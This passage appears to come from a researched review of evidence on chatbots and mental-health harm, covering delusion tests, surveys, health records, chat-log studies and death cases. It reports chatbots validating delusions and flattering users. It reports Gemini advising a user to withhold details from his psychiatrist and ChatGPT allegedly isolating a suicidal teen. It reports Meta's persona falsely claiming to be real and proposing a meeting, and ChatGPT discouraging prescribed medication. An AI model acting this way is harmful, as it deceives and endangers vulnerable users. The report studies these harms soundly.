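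The very low rates partly reflect a demanding standard, as the last column indicates. The researchers also scored only the reply to the 21st message, so a chatbot that had suggested help earlier could fail for not repeating the suggestion. Another Claude model judged the replies and might have favoured models from its own family, but its scores closely matched those of a researcher who rated 80 replies without seeing how the hints had been delivered (κ = 0.93).

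Experts can disagree about what a good response is. Peart and her co-authors cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some gave priority to safety and others to keeping the person engaged or to their cultural background. A standard agreed by two support workers from one London service is reasonable, but other professionals might choose a different one.

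### How conversation history changes replies to delusions

Twenty turns is still short compared with Jonas's three months. Mehta and colleagues found signs in chat logs that a chatbot's earlier delusional replies make later ones more likely, but they could not separate this effect from everything else happening to the users.

Nicholls and colleagues isolated the effect of conversation history by giving five models the same earlier conversation. A researcher had played "Lee", a withdrawn and depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an earlier OpenAI model. The team then sent each model a set of worrying messages with none of this history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116. The models treated the earlier replies as their own. Human raters, who did not know which model they were reading, scored each reply from 0 to 3 for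 risk and for safety.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast already averaged 1.65 without any history, so a short test would have detected its risk. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant instead became more protective once they had some history. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns. A one-message test would therefore have underestimated how risky some models were and how protective others were.

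The two safer models often admitted fault before changing their approach. GPT-5.2 wrote in one reply that it "should have redirected much more firmly" earlier. This shows that a model can correct itself after a long run of bad replies, although nobody knows whether a real person in Lee's state would accept the correction. Claude also lapsed in a few replies, accepting parts of the delusion while arguing against acting on it.

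Gemini did this more often. It urged Lee to keep taking his medication, but the reason it gave was that he could then go on recording faults in the simulation. It also advised him not to tell his psychiatrist the details of his experience. When the researchers revealed that the conversation was a test, Gemini accurately described what it had done wrong.

Models differed in similar ways when tested with Sterna and colleagues' 30-day script. Claude Sonnet 4 and three other models never treated the simulated man's experiences as possible signs of illness, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so from day 6. GPT-5.1 Instant did so consistently from day 21 but never advised him to step back from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that advice on day 3, which the researchers consider premature.

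Neither study included much repetition. Sterna's team ran one conversation per model. Nicholls's team mostly collected one reply to each message, and all the messages were about the same fictional man. The large differences between models are probably real, but the small ones may not be.

### Tests and everyday products

Nicholls, Sterna and Peart all tried to compare models under equal conditions. Nicholls and Peart did this through an interface for software developers, without the instructions and filters that an operator may add. The chatbot on a user's phone may therefore be safer or less safe than the tested model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of two ChatGPT models over 56 conversations, compares the developer interface directly with the ordinary chat window, which researchers almost never use for testing.

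Another option is to study conversations with real people. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns from users of GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. A language model sorted users' messages into five types, such as distress or a request for help, and replies into seven, such as advice or a follow-up question. The researchers used these labels to estimate how likely each chatbot is to give each type of reply to each type of message.

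When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to offer practical support such as advice. Replika tended to ask questions and express care. Most of the practitioners in Cha's study wanted chatbots to ask questions first. But over four weeks with the same users, GPT-4.1 asked fewer and fewer follow-up questions when they were distressed, a change that a single-session test cannot detect.

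Real conversations, however, make products harder to compare. The GPT-4.1 users took part in a study, while the Character.AI and Replika users chose which of their conversations to donate. Differences between the chatbots may therefore come partly from their users.

### What a failed test proves in court

Published tests would be most useful to Jonas's parents for showing that the harm was foreseeable. After Clark's study appeared in August 2025, the operator of a companion app could hardly claim to be surprised that such a chatbot might support a teenager's plan to withdraw from everyone. The study would help the parents only if it came out before Jonas was hurt or the operator had seen similar results in its own tests.

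Tests can also support the claim that a safer design was feasible. Nicholls and colleagues call the reinforcement of delusions a preventable failure, and argue that other developers should now match the safer models. The operator could answer that a general-purpose assistant is a different product from a chatbot that acts as a devoted friend, or that a more cautious Wren would alarm users who are well. The parents could reply better if they tested Wren itself with one change, such as the added safeguard that Fan and colleagues used, and counted false alarms as well as failures.

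These tests cannot prove that anyone was harmed, because their users do not exist. In the OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026), an entry in an automated log of AI incidents, software classified Nicholls's study as a case in which the use of Grok had "directly led to harm", although the only person who had talked to a chatbot as Lee was a researcher. The tests' failure rates also do not measure how often chatbots cause harm, because the researchers chose situations in which a bad reply was likely to matter.

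The parents could use Nicholls's method in their own case. If the operator kept Jonas's chat log, an expert could feed it to a safer chatbot and record what that chatbot would have written on the night he was hurt. This would give the court evidence of the reply Jonas could have received, but the court would still have to judge whether he would have listened.

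## Evidence from real use: chat logs, health records and surveys

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and evidence of their conversations appears in company statistics, medical notes, research archives and online forums. These records include seriously ill people, whom trials usually leave out. But the people in them chose whether to talk to a chatbot, so heavy use and illness can occur together without one causing the other.

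### How many teenagers look for support

Estimates range from under 3% of teenagers to almost three quarters, mainly because researchers ask different questions. Common Sense Media, an American consumer advocacy organisation, published the highest figure in 2025. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of a very broad framing. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports an autumn 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21.

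The largest surveys are British. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* covers almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales. For *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24,132 students, mostly aged 11 to 18, in English schools and colleges in the first half of 2025.

| Survey | What the young people had done | Share |
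|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Used AI chatbots as "companions" | 72% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Used an AI chatbot for mental health support in the past year | 25% |
| McBain and colleagues | Ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| McClain and colleagues | Used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| McClain and colleagues | Used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
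| Okechukwu and colleagues | Named AI among their sources of mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |

The 72% is hard to reconcile with Pew's survey, in which only 64% of teenagers used chatbots. Common Sense Media must have used a broader definition of a companion or a different sort of sample. The two British figures differ ninefold, and Okechukwu and colleagues think how the question was framed explains part of the gap. Many surveys ask what people use AI for and offer mental health as one answer. Theirs asked where students had found mental health support and listed AI beside websites and specialist services. A girl who tells ChatGPT about a fight with her best friend might say yes to the American question about feeling sad or angry, yet not think she had found mental health support. More than half of the students were also in the school years for ages 11 to 14, so they were younger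 than the people in the other surveys.

Estimates for adults vary just as much. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which the share of AI users who use it for their mental health ranges from 3% to 70% across studies.

Parents often don't know that their children talk to chatbots. About half of the parents in Pew's survey said that their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. In McBain and colleagues' survey, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. An operator that expects parents to notice when something goes wrong is relying on people who mostly don't know that the conversations exist. Jonas's parents may have been unaware of his conversations for three months.

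### Older adults

Among adults, use of chatbots for comfort or company falls steeply with age, according to a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

| Ever use chatbots for | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Companionship | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

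The University of Michigan's poll of 2,883 Americans aged 50 to 97 does not necessarily contradict this, although 12% of them said in February 2025 that they had used AI for "social connection". The National Poll on Healthy Aging's *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI* (2025) contained one question about technologies "that you speak to", such as Siri or Alexa, and another about those "that you type to", such as ChatGPT, and the 12% combines the answers. It could therefore include people who asked Alexa to ring their daughter. Brewer, who worked on the poll, reports in *Older adults are using AI* that half of the respondents had used a voice assistant in the past year, but only a quarter had used a chatbot.

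The National Poll on Healthy Aging found that 46% of older adults had little or no trust in information from AI, and that half were not confident they could spot its mistakes. Among those who had used AI, 70% had at least some trust in it, compared with 34% of those who had not. Experience may have reassured them, or people who already trusted AI may have been more willing to try it.

Both surveys probably miss the older people who need the most protection. People with moderate dementia are unlikely to complete a questionnaire, and a household poll leaves out most care home residents. If a relative sets up a talking companion for one of them, surveys of older adults are unlikely to count it.

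### What OpenAI's figures count

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis.

| Sign | Active users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

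The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. In the second row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones. OpenAI warned that these were initial estimates and might change materially, but researchers were still citing them a year later.

Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. OpenAI didn't publish a user total with its estimates, so commentators have used their own. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, of which ChatGPT is only one. If ChatGPT alone had that many, 0.07% would be 490,000 people, and if it had 900 million, 630,000. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* used the 800 million that Sam Altman had announced that month and got 560,000.

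None of these figures is a count of people harmed. OpenAI estimated how many users showed possible signs of an emergency, whatever they were asking for, but Windows Central described its 560,000 as users turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. OpenAI's system also flags some people who are well. Suppose 5 users in 10,000 are psychotic or manic, and the system finds four of them but wrongly flags three of the other 9,995. It would then flag 7 in 10,000, or 0.07%, and almost half of those people would be well, even though the system was right about more than 99.9% of users.

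The figures also don't measure what ChatGPT contributed. People developed psychosis long before chatbots existed, and some people with psychosis now use ChatGPT, just as they use search engines. To estimate the harm, OpenAI would have to know how many of these users would have been just as ill without it. ChatGPT might have made some of them worse, and calmed others or led them to see a doctor. The number of people in crisis could also be higher than the estimate, because the system can't detect suspicions that users hide.

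The estimate matters for foreseeability even if it is several times too high. A company that expects hundreds of thousands of possibly psychotic users a week cannot treat one of them as an unforeseeable exception. At the same rate, a companion app with a million weekly users would have about 700 such users a week. The app's actual rate might be higher if lonely and distressed people are more likely to download a companion.

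Company statistics depend on definitions as much as survey results do. McBain and colleagues had a language model classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. The share about mental health was 0.21% when they counted only real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, or 23 times as many, when they counted every conversation that touched on the subject. An operator could truthfully publish either figure, so a regulator who wanted to compare companies would have to tell them which definition to use.

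### Psychiatric records in Tennessee and Denmark

Medical notes are more direct evidence of illness, because a clinician has met the patient. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for words related to AI in the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes to remove chance matches, which left 73 patients.

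Seventeen of the 73 had used AI for ordinary tasks, such as finding recipes. Another 28 had delusions that involved AI, but their notes mentioned no chatbot use. According to their notes, the last 28, or 0.013% of all the patients, had used a chatbot in a way that made their psychosis worse.

Seventeen of these 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the patients with unremarkable use and 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues infer that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness.

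A first episode during chatbot use does not mean that the chatbot caused it. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and had brought on new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. In six others the AI had become the object of the delusion, and one case fitted no category. Since 17 of the 28 were in a first episode, at least seven first-episode patients must be among the 18 whose symptoms the chatbot seemed to have worsened, not started. All but three of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication. If Jonas was already falling ill when he met Wren, he would resemble the typical patient in this group.

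Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model it later had to correct for sycophancy. Bergson and colleagues note the timing but say that their design cannot establish a cause. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks because about 57% of the study period came after the release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. More people were also using chatbots by then, and clinicians had probably begun to ask about them.

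The real number of cases is almost certainly higher than 28. The count includes only patients who told a clinician about the chatbot and whose clinician recorded it in words the search would catch. If this happened in one case out of ten, the true figure would be 280 patients, or 0.13%. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, adds that some patients mention the chatbot but not what they told it. The count also omits people who never sought treatment or went elsewhere. However, the raters may have wrongly included some cases, because they judged from notes, without chat logs, and agreed on about 86% of cases before a third person settled the rest.

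The 0.013% also doesn't measure the risk of using a chatbot. It is a share of all 215,712 patients, who include people with every kind of mental health problem, and nobody knows how many of them used one. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, estimates of such use among patients are largely missing. If only a tenth had used chatbots, the same 28 cases would be 0.13% of users.

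In Denmark, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard had already searched the case notes of a large psychiatric service. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful part. This count is not comparable with the Vanderbilt team's smaller one, because the Danish researchers counted possible harm to mental health in general, while the Vanderbilt team counted only psychosis. Together, the two studies show that clinicians in two very different health systems have independently recorded such cases.

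Neither study provides much evidence about children or older people. The 28 patients at Vanderbilt were between 17 and 66, with a median age of 27.5. This may reflect who uses chatbots, or the ages at which psychosis usually begins. Older patients may also be undercounted, because a doctor who sees an 80-year-old with new delusions might look for dementia or an infection and not think to ask about chatbots.

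### The logs of 19 people who reported harm

Chat logs contain the words that the user read, which medical notes leave out. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 people, or their families, who reported psychological harm. Mehta and colleagues apparently used logs from the same 19 people for their two-way model, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

The team listed 28 things to look for and had a language model label every message. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and in 37.5% they told users that they or their ideas were of great significance. One user was told that an idea was the kind of thing that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". About half of the users believed that they had made scientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel.

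Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. The chatbots did worse when users wrote about hurting other people, but how much worse is unclear because the paper gives the rate of encouragement as 17% in one place and 33.3% in another.

The software made mistakes here too. Two researchers read every message it had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 labelled suicidal and 82 of the 133 labelled violent. Without that check, the paper would have overstated the number of violent messages by more than half. OpenAI's estimates rely on the same general kind of automatic detection, applied to far more conversations than anyone could read.

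Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. When a user expressed such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Moore and colleagues suspect that this behaviour keeps people talking. But people who already plan to talk for a long time may also be more inclined to flirt, and the logs are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

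The harder problem is that the study had no comparison group. Everyone in it had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The same chatbots may have flattered millions of other users just as often without harming them. In that case, flattery would be at most part of the cause, and something about these 19 people or their circumstances would have to explain the rest. The logs are better evidence of how the chatbots behaved towards people in serious trouble than of what caused the harm. Most of the conversations in which the model could be identified were with GPT-4o, and the four participants who answered questions about themselves were aged between 30 and 55.

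### Companion users and teenagers' posts

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika who had come forward for reasons other than harm. They assessed whether users relied on the companion compulsively, exclusively or in a way that weakened their own judgement, and separately whether this reliance had visibly led to harm.

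At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations (about 72), though in only 9.8% of the users' individual messages. Visible harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations (about 12), so at least 60 of the 72 with signs of overreliance contained no visible harm. If a user asks a companion chatbot for comfort every evening, that is therefore a reason to look more closely, but not yet to intervene. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companies respond in steps to patterns that recur and build up, instead of reacting to single messages.

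These proportions are not rates for companion users in general. The donors came from the 303 users surveyed in *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), and 136 of those users declined to share their chats, perhaps those with the most sensitive ones. Nguyen and colleagues also excluded 41 conversations that were pure role-play, because a character's despair may not reflect how the user feels. Transcripts also contain only the harm that users mention, and someone who has stopped seeing friends may never tell the chatbot.

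Hwang and colleagues also had 110 companion users talk once a week to a generic chatbot. By the third week, participants saw it much as they saw their own companion. A companion apparently feels like somebody partly because of the user's habits and expectations, which an operator can encourage but did not create alone.

Teenagers' online posts are the nearest equivalent to their chat logs. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities to 3,930 that software judged likely to come from someone aged 13 to 17. The people posting described comfort, a place to explore who they were and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations. They also described dependence, neglected schoolwork, companions that turned romantic or sexual against their wishes, and grief when a service went down or changed its model.

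Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation or grief. Kim and colleagues found that an impersonal style made children feel less close to a chatbot. But these posts suggest that just reminding a teenager who is already attached that the chatbot is a program will do little to help. Namvarpour and colleagues therefore call for designs that help users leave, and for control over what the companion remembers.

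These posts can't be used to estimate how common any of this is. The researchers searched for words associated with attachment and distress and told the software to favour passages about dependence, so contented users were less likely to appear. Nobody verified the writers' ages. In a check of 1,000 posts, 95% of those the software labelled as relevant to teenagers were relevant, but it missed about a quarter of the relevant posts.

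### Users who say that a chatbot helped them

McBain and colleagues report that 91.7% of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it helpful. Among the English students who had used AI for support, 55.9% found it helpful and 12.8% unhelpful. The answer options account for much of the difference. The Americans could choose "very helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and two thirds chose "somewhat helpful", which the researchers counted as helpful. The English students could answer "neither helpful nor unhelpful", and 31.4% did. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes another American survey, in which about half of the young people who used AI for support were neutral to negative about it. Those who used it in place of professional care were especially dissatisfied.

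A user's approval is also weak evidence that the advice was good. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated replies that flattered them more highly, and McBain and colleagues suspect that a similar effect explains their own result. People who disliked their first attempt may have stopped, so that most of the remaining regular users were satisfied.

Still, in the English survey, Okechukwu and colleagues found that 92.1% of the students who used AI for support had also found help elsewhere, nearly half of them from health or social services. Only 52 of the 24,132 students surveyed had relied on AI alone, so the survey does not support the idea that young people are broadly replacing human help with chatbots. But 63.2% of those who used AI wanted more support than they had. For them a chatbot seems to have been a stopgap, and taking it away would not by itself have given them access to a counsellor.

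Nguyen and colleagues note that some users credit companion chatbots with easing suicidal thoughts. A person who says that a chatbot kept them from a suicide attempt may well be right, and nobody can describe what happened better than they can, but they cannot know what they would have done without it. A family who believe that a chatbot led to a death cannot know what would have happened without it either, so it would be inconsistent to accept one kind of testimony and dismiss the other.

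Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, cite interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis. None had used a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them to one, and some found the referral distressing. A safeguard that makes a chatbot give a phone number and end the conversation could therefore take away a source of comfort without replacing it.

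The wider public is more pessimistic about chatbots than their users are. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey in which 39% of American adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% thought they do more to help. No more than 7% of any age group used chatbots for companionship, so most of these people were judging something they had not experienced.

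### Distress that leads people to chatbots

In both British surveys, young people in difficulty used chatbots for support more often than others did. The English students were more likely to have done so if they were often lonely, had harmed themselves or had symptoms of depression and anxiety. The same pattern would appear if these problems led young people to use chatbots and the chatbots had no effect on the problems (reverse causation), so it does not establish that chatbots caused them.

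In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 200 are depressed. If 40% of the depressed teenagers and 20% of the others try a chatbot, 80 of the 240 users (33%) are depressed, compared with 120 of the 760 non-users (16%). Depression is about twice as common among users even though the chatbot has harmed nobody.

In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey, 38% of teenagers who had been victims of serious violence had used a chatbot for mental health support, compared with 23% of those with no experience of violence. The attack, or the circumstances around it, probably left the victims needing someone to talk to, since it is hard to see how asking a chatbot for support would get many teenagers attacked.

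Olisaeloka and colleagues suggested that heavy use may be an early symptom of an illness that it then makes worse, so cause and effect can run both ways in the same person. If Jonas's messages were calm in the first weeks and his suspicions appeared only later, it is less likely that illness drove him to the app. However, an illness that began in the second month by coincidence would produce the same pattern.

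The rates differ too much in what they measure for anyone to rank or combine them.

| Rate | What the researchers or company counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (OpenAI) | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | All active ChatGPT users in one week |
| 0.013% (Bergson and colleagues) | Patients whose notes link chatbot use to worse psychosis | Mental health patients at one centre over more than three years |
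| 15.5% (Moore and colleagues) | Messages with delusional thinking | Messages from 19 users who reported harm |
| 10.5% (Nguyen and colleagues) | Conversations with visible harm | 114 conversations that companion users donated |

Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% is less than a fifth of OpenAI's 0.07% of users, although they write that it "converges" with OpenAI's figures. It is close only to OpenAI's 0.01% of messages, and that is a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. The Vanderbilt figure also includes only cases in which a clinician recorded that the chatbot made the patient worse, while OpenAI counted possible signs of illness.

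A better study would follow a large group of users from before they fell ill and link their chat logs to their later health. Zuromski and colleagues found no studies that tracked young chatbot users' suicide risk over time or examined their real conversations. OpenAI can search the conversations of all its users, but Moore and colleagues had to find participants through a support group, journalists and word of mouth. They want companies to give independent researchers anonymised data on suspected harms, including borderline cases that never reach a hospital or a court.

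## Case reports of deaths and delusions

Families, journalists, lawyers and doctors have made a small number of cases public, usually because someone died or went to hospital and left a chat log. Each case follows one person from day to day, which no survey does. But accounts of a death often mix evidence from a transcript or death certificate with the family's allegations and the company's response, and these deserve different weight.

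### Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become romantically and sexually attached to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His parents remember a caring, bright boy who loved spending time with his family, according to CBN News' *AI Warning* (2026). His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges in a lawsuit that the chatbot caused his death. According to her complaint, he wrote about coming home to the character in his last exchange with the chatbot, and it encouraged him.

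If so, the model may have continued a love scene without detecting what he meant, much as some chatbots in Clark's test missed a veiled reference to suicide. The reply would then be an error rather than manipulation, but an operator can still be at fault for an error it should have tested for.

Character.AI declined to comment on the suit. Horwitz (2025) reported in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that the company said it prominently tells users its characters are not real people and has placed safeguards on their conversations with children. The disclosure would matter most if Sewell had thought he was talking to a human being. It is less relevant to attachment, because the teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' study felt guilt and grief over companions they knew to be artificial.

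Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents filed a complaint against OpenAI, along with excerpts from his ChatGPT conversations. He started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and by November he was telling it about suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it encouraged him to think positively until January, then began giving him information he could use to harm himself. They also say that it discouraged him from confiding in his mother and advised him not to leave a sign in view that might have led his family to step in. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the central claim is that ChatGPT isolated him from the people who loved him.

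OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Claims Journal (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It added that, by his own account, he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he got around ChatGPT's warnings by pretending to write about a fictional character, found similar information elsewhere, and told ChatGPT that people he had reached out to ignored him. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) describes the excerpts in the complaint as selective and says that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

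Much of this is compatible with the parents' account. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and, between those messages, discourage a boy from talking to his mother. The referrals suggest that one safeguard often worked, but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that the complaint counts 377 messages flagged by OpenAI's own monitoring. If that figure is right, the company had warning signs about this user, although an automatic flag does not mean that an employee read the messages.

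Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger even without ChatGPT. ChatGPT could still have made a difference, since most people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide, and a bad reply may do the most harm to someone already at risk.

### Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, whom friends called Bue, was a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey. A stroke in 2017 had ended his career. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

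Bue exchanged messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta itself had created. His family gave the transcript to Horwitz, a Reuters journalist. It is only about a thousand words long, so the exchange did not escalate over months. Bue at first addressed Billie as a sister and suggested that she visit him. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he never asked for romance. The chatbot told him it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love" and proposed that they meet that weekend. When he asked repeatedly whether Billie was real, it assured him that she was, and then gave him an address in New York and a door code.

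On 25 March Bue's wife, Linda, and his daughter tried to talk him out of going. Linda hid his phone, and his son called the police, who said they could not stop him. That evening Bue hurried off with a suitcase to catch a train, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. The death certificate lists blunt force injuries of the neck as the cause.

Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it lets chatbots tell users that they are real. The conversation opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. "AI" remained in small type under the name, which also had a blue tick, Meta's sign of an authentic profile. A healthy reader might have worked out which of these signals to believe, but Bue had asked directly whether Billie was real and got a false answer.

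Of the five deaths described here, this one has the clearest link between a particular reply and what the person did next. The family found no other New York friend in his calls or texts, so he would almost certainly not have set out without the invitation. His daughter believes an honest answer about whether the chatbot was real would probably have deterred him. The fall was an accident, and his poor health may have contributed to it, but it was arguably foreseeable that a confused person might act on such an invitation and get hurt. The family had tried almost everything short of force to stop him.

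### Meta's internal chatbot rules

Reuters also obtained a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reports that the standards allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The standards prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and stated that their examples were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" replies.

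Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and contrary to company policy, which he said prohibits sexual role play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta kept the rules that allow false information and romantic role play with adults, and declined to provide the revised document.

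Horwitz found that the document did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. That omission matters more to Bue's case than the rules about children, which had nothing to do with his death. An omission is weaker evidence of intent than a written permission, but it is still evidence of how much care the company took, since a persona that flirts on a service with many older users will eventually encounter someone who takes it literally. Four months after Bue died, a Reuters reporter tried Billie and found that it still suggested dates.

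Two of Horwitz's sources gave a possible motive. They said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded product managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this account, which, unlike the written standards, relies on unnamed sources.

### Suzanne Adams

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Soelberg had posted many of his conversations with ChatGPT online. He called the chatbot "Bobby" and considered it his best friend. When he claimed that his mother had tried to poison him through the air vents of his car, ChatGPT treated the claim as credible. It also interpreted symbols on a restaurant receipt as references to his mother and a demon, and rated his risk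 of delusion as close to zero.

Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him, and that neither death would have occurred without his "relationship" with it. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* notes that the complaint also mentions a 2018 divorce and a struggle with alcohol. Police reports from late 2018 on describe suicide threats and attempts. OpenAI's motion concerned the case's overlap with a second lawsuit, brought for Adams's estate, and did not address what ChatGPT had written.

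Given his history, Soelberg might have become paranoid without a chatbot, but his illness alone explains less well why he came to suspect his mother. ChatGPT's replies about the vents and the receipt are directly relevant to that. Richard Seeborg, the federal judge in the case, observed that what caused Adams's death and what caused her son's are not necessarily the same question. ChatGPT could have helped to make her a target even if Soelberg would have killed himself anyway.

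Adams was not the user in the conversations that preceded her death. A warning on her son's screen could have protected her only if he had believed it, and she had no settings of her own to change. Arguments about what a user agreed to or should have noticed therefore do not apply to her.

### Two patients whose doctors saw the chats

Clinical reports describe less extreme outcomes than the lawsuits, but they usually include a proper examination and discuss other diagnoses. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He came to a London emergency department a week after taking psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He had slept about five hours in six nights and believed that his brain had been perfected and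 that scientists should study it.

He gave his doctors the transcript of a long conversation with ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o) that continued until he was in the emergency department. ChatGPT told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it said that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care, and so treated his request for help as a sign that he was well. When he asked whether its answers were correct, it assured him that they were, citing among other things "a deep care for you".

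The transcript also contains sensible advice. ChatGPT told him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan and not to publish a two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic that the emergency doctors had prescribed. He declined the drug and said that the chatbot's advice had influenced him. The doctors then detained him under the Mental Health Act.

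Shah and Morrin diagnosed a manic episode with psychotic symptoms, brought on by drugs. They considered schizophrenia and schizoaffective disorder less likely because the patient's mood symptoms were prominent, the episode followed heavy drug use, and he eventually recovered without antipsychotics. Only longer follow-up could rule out bipolar disorder.

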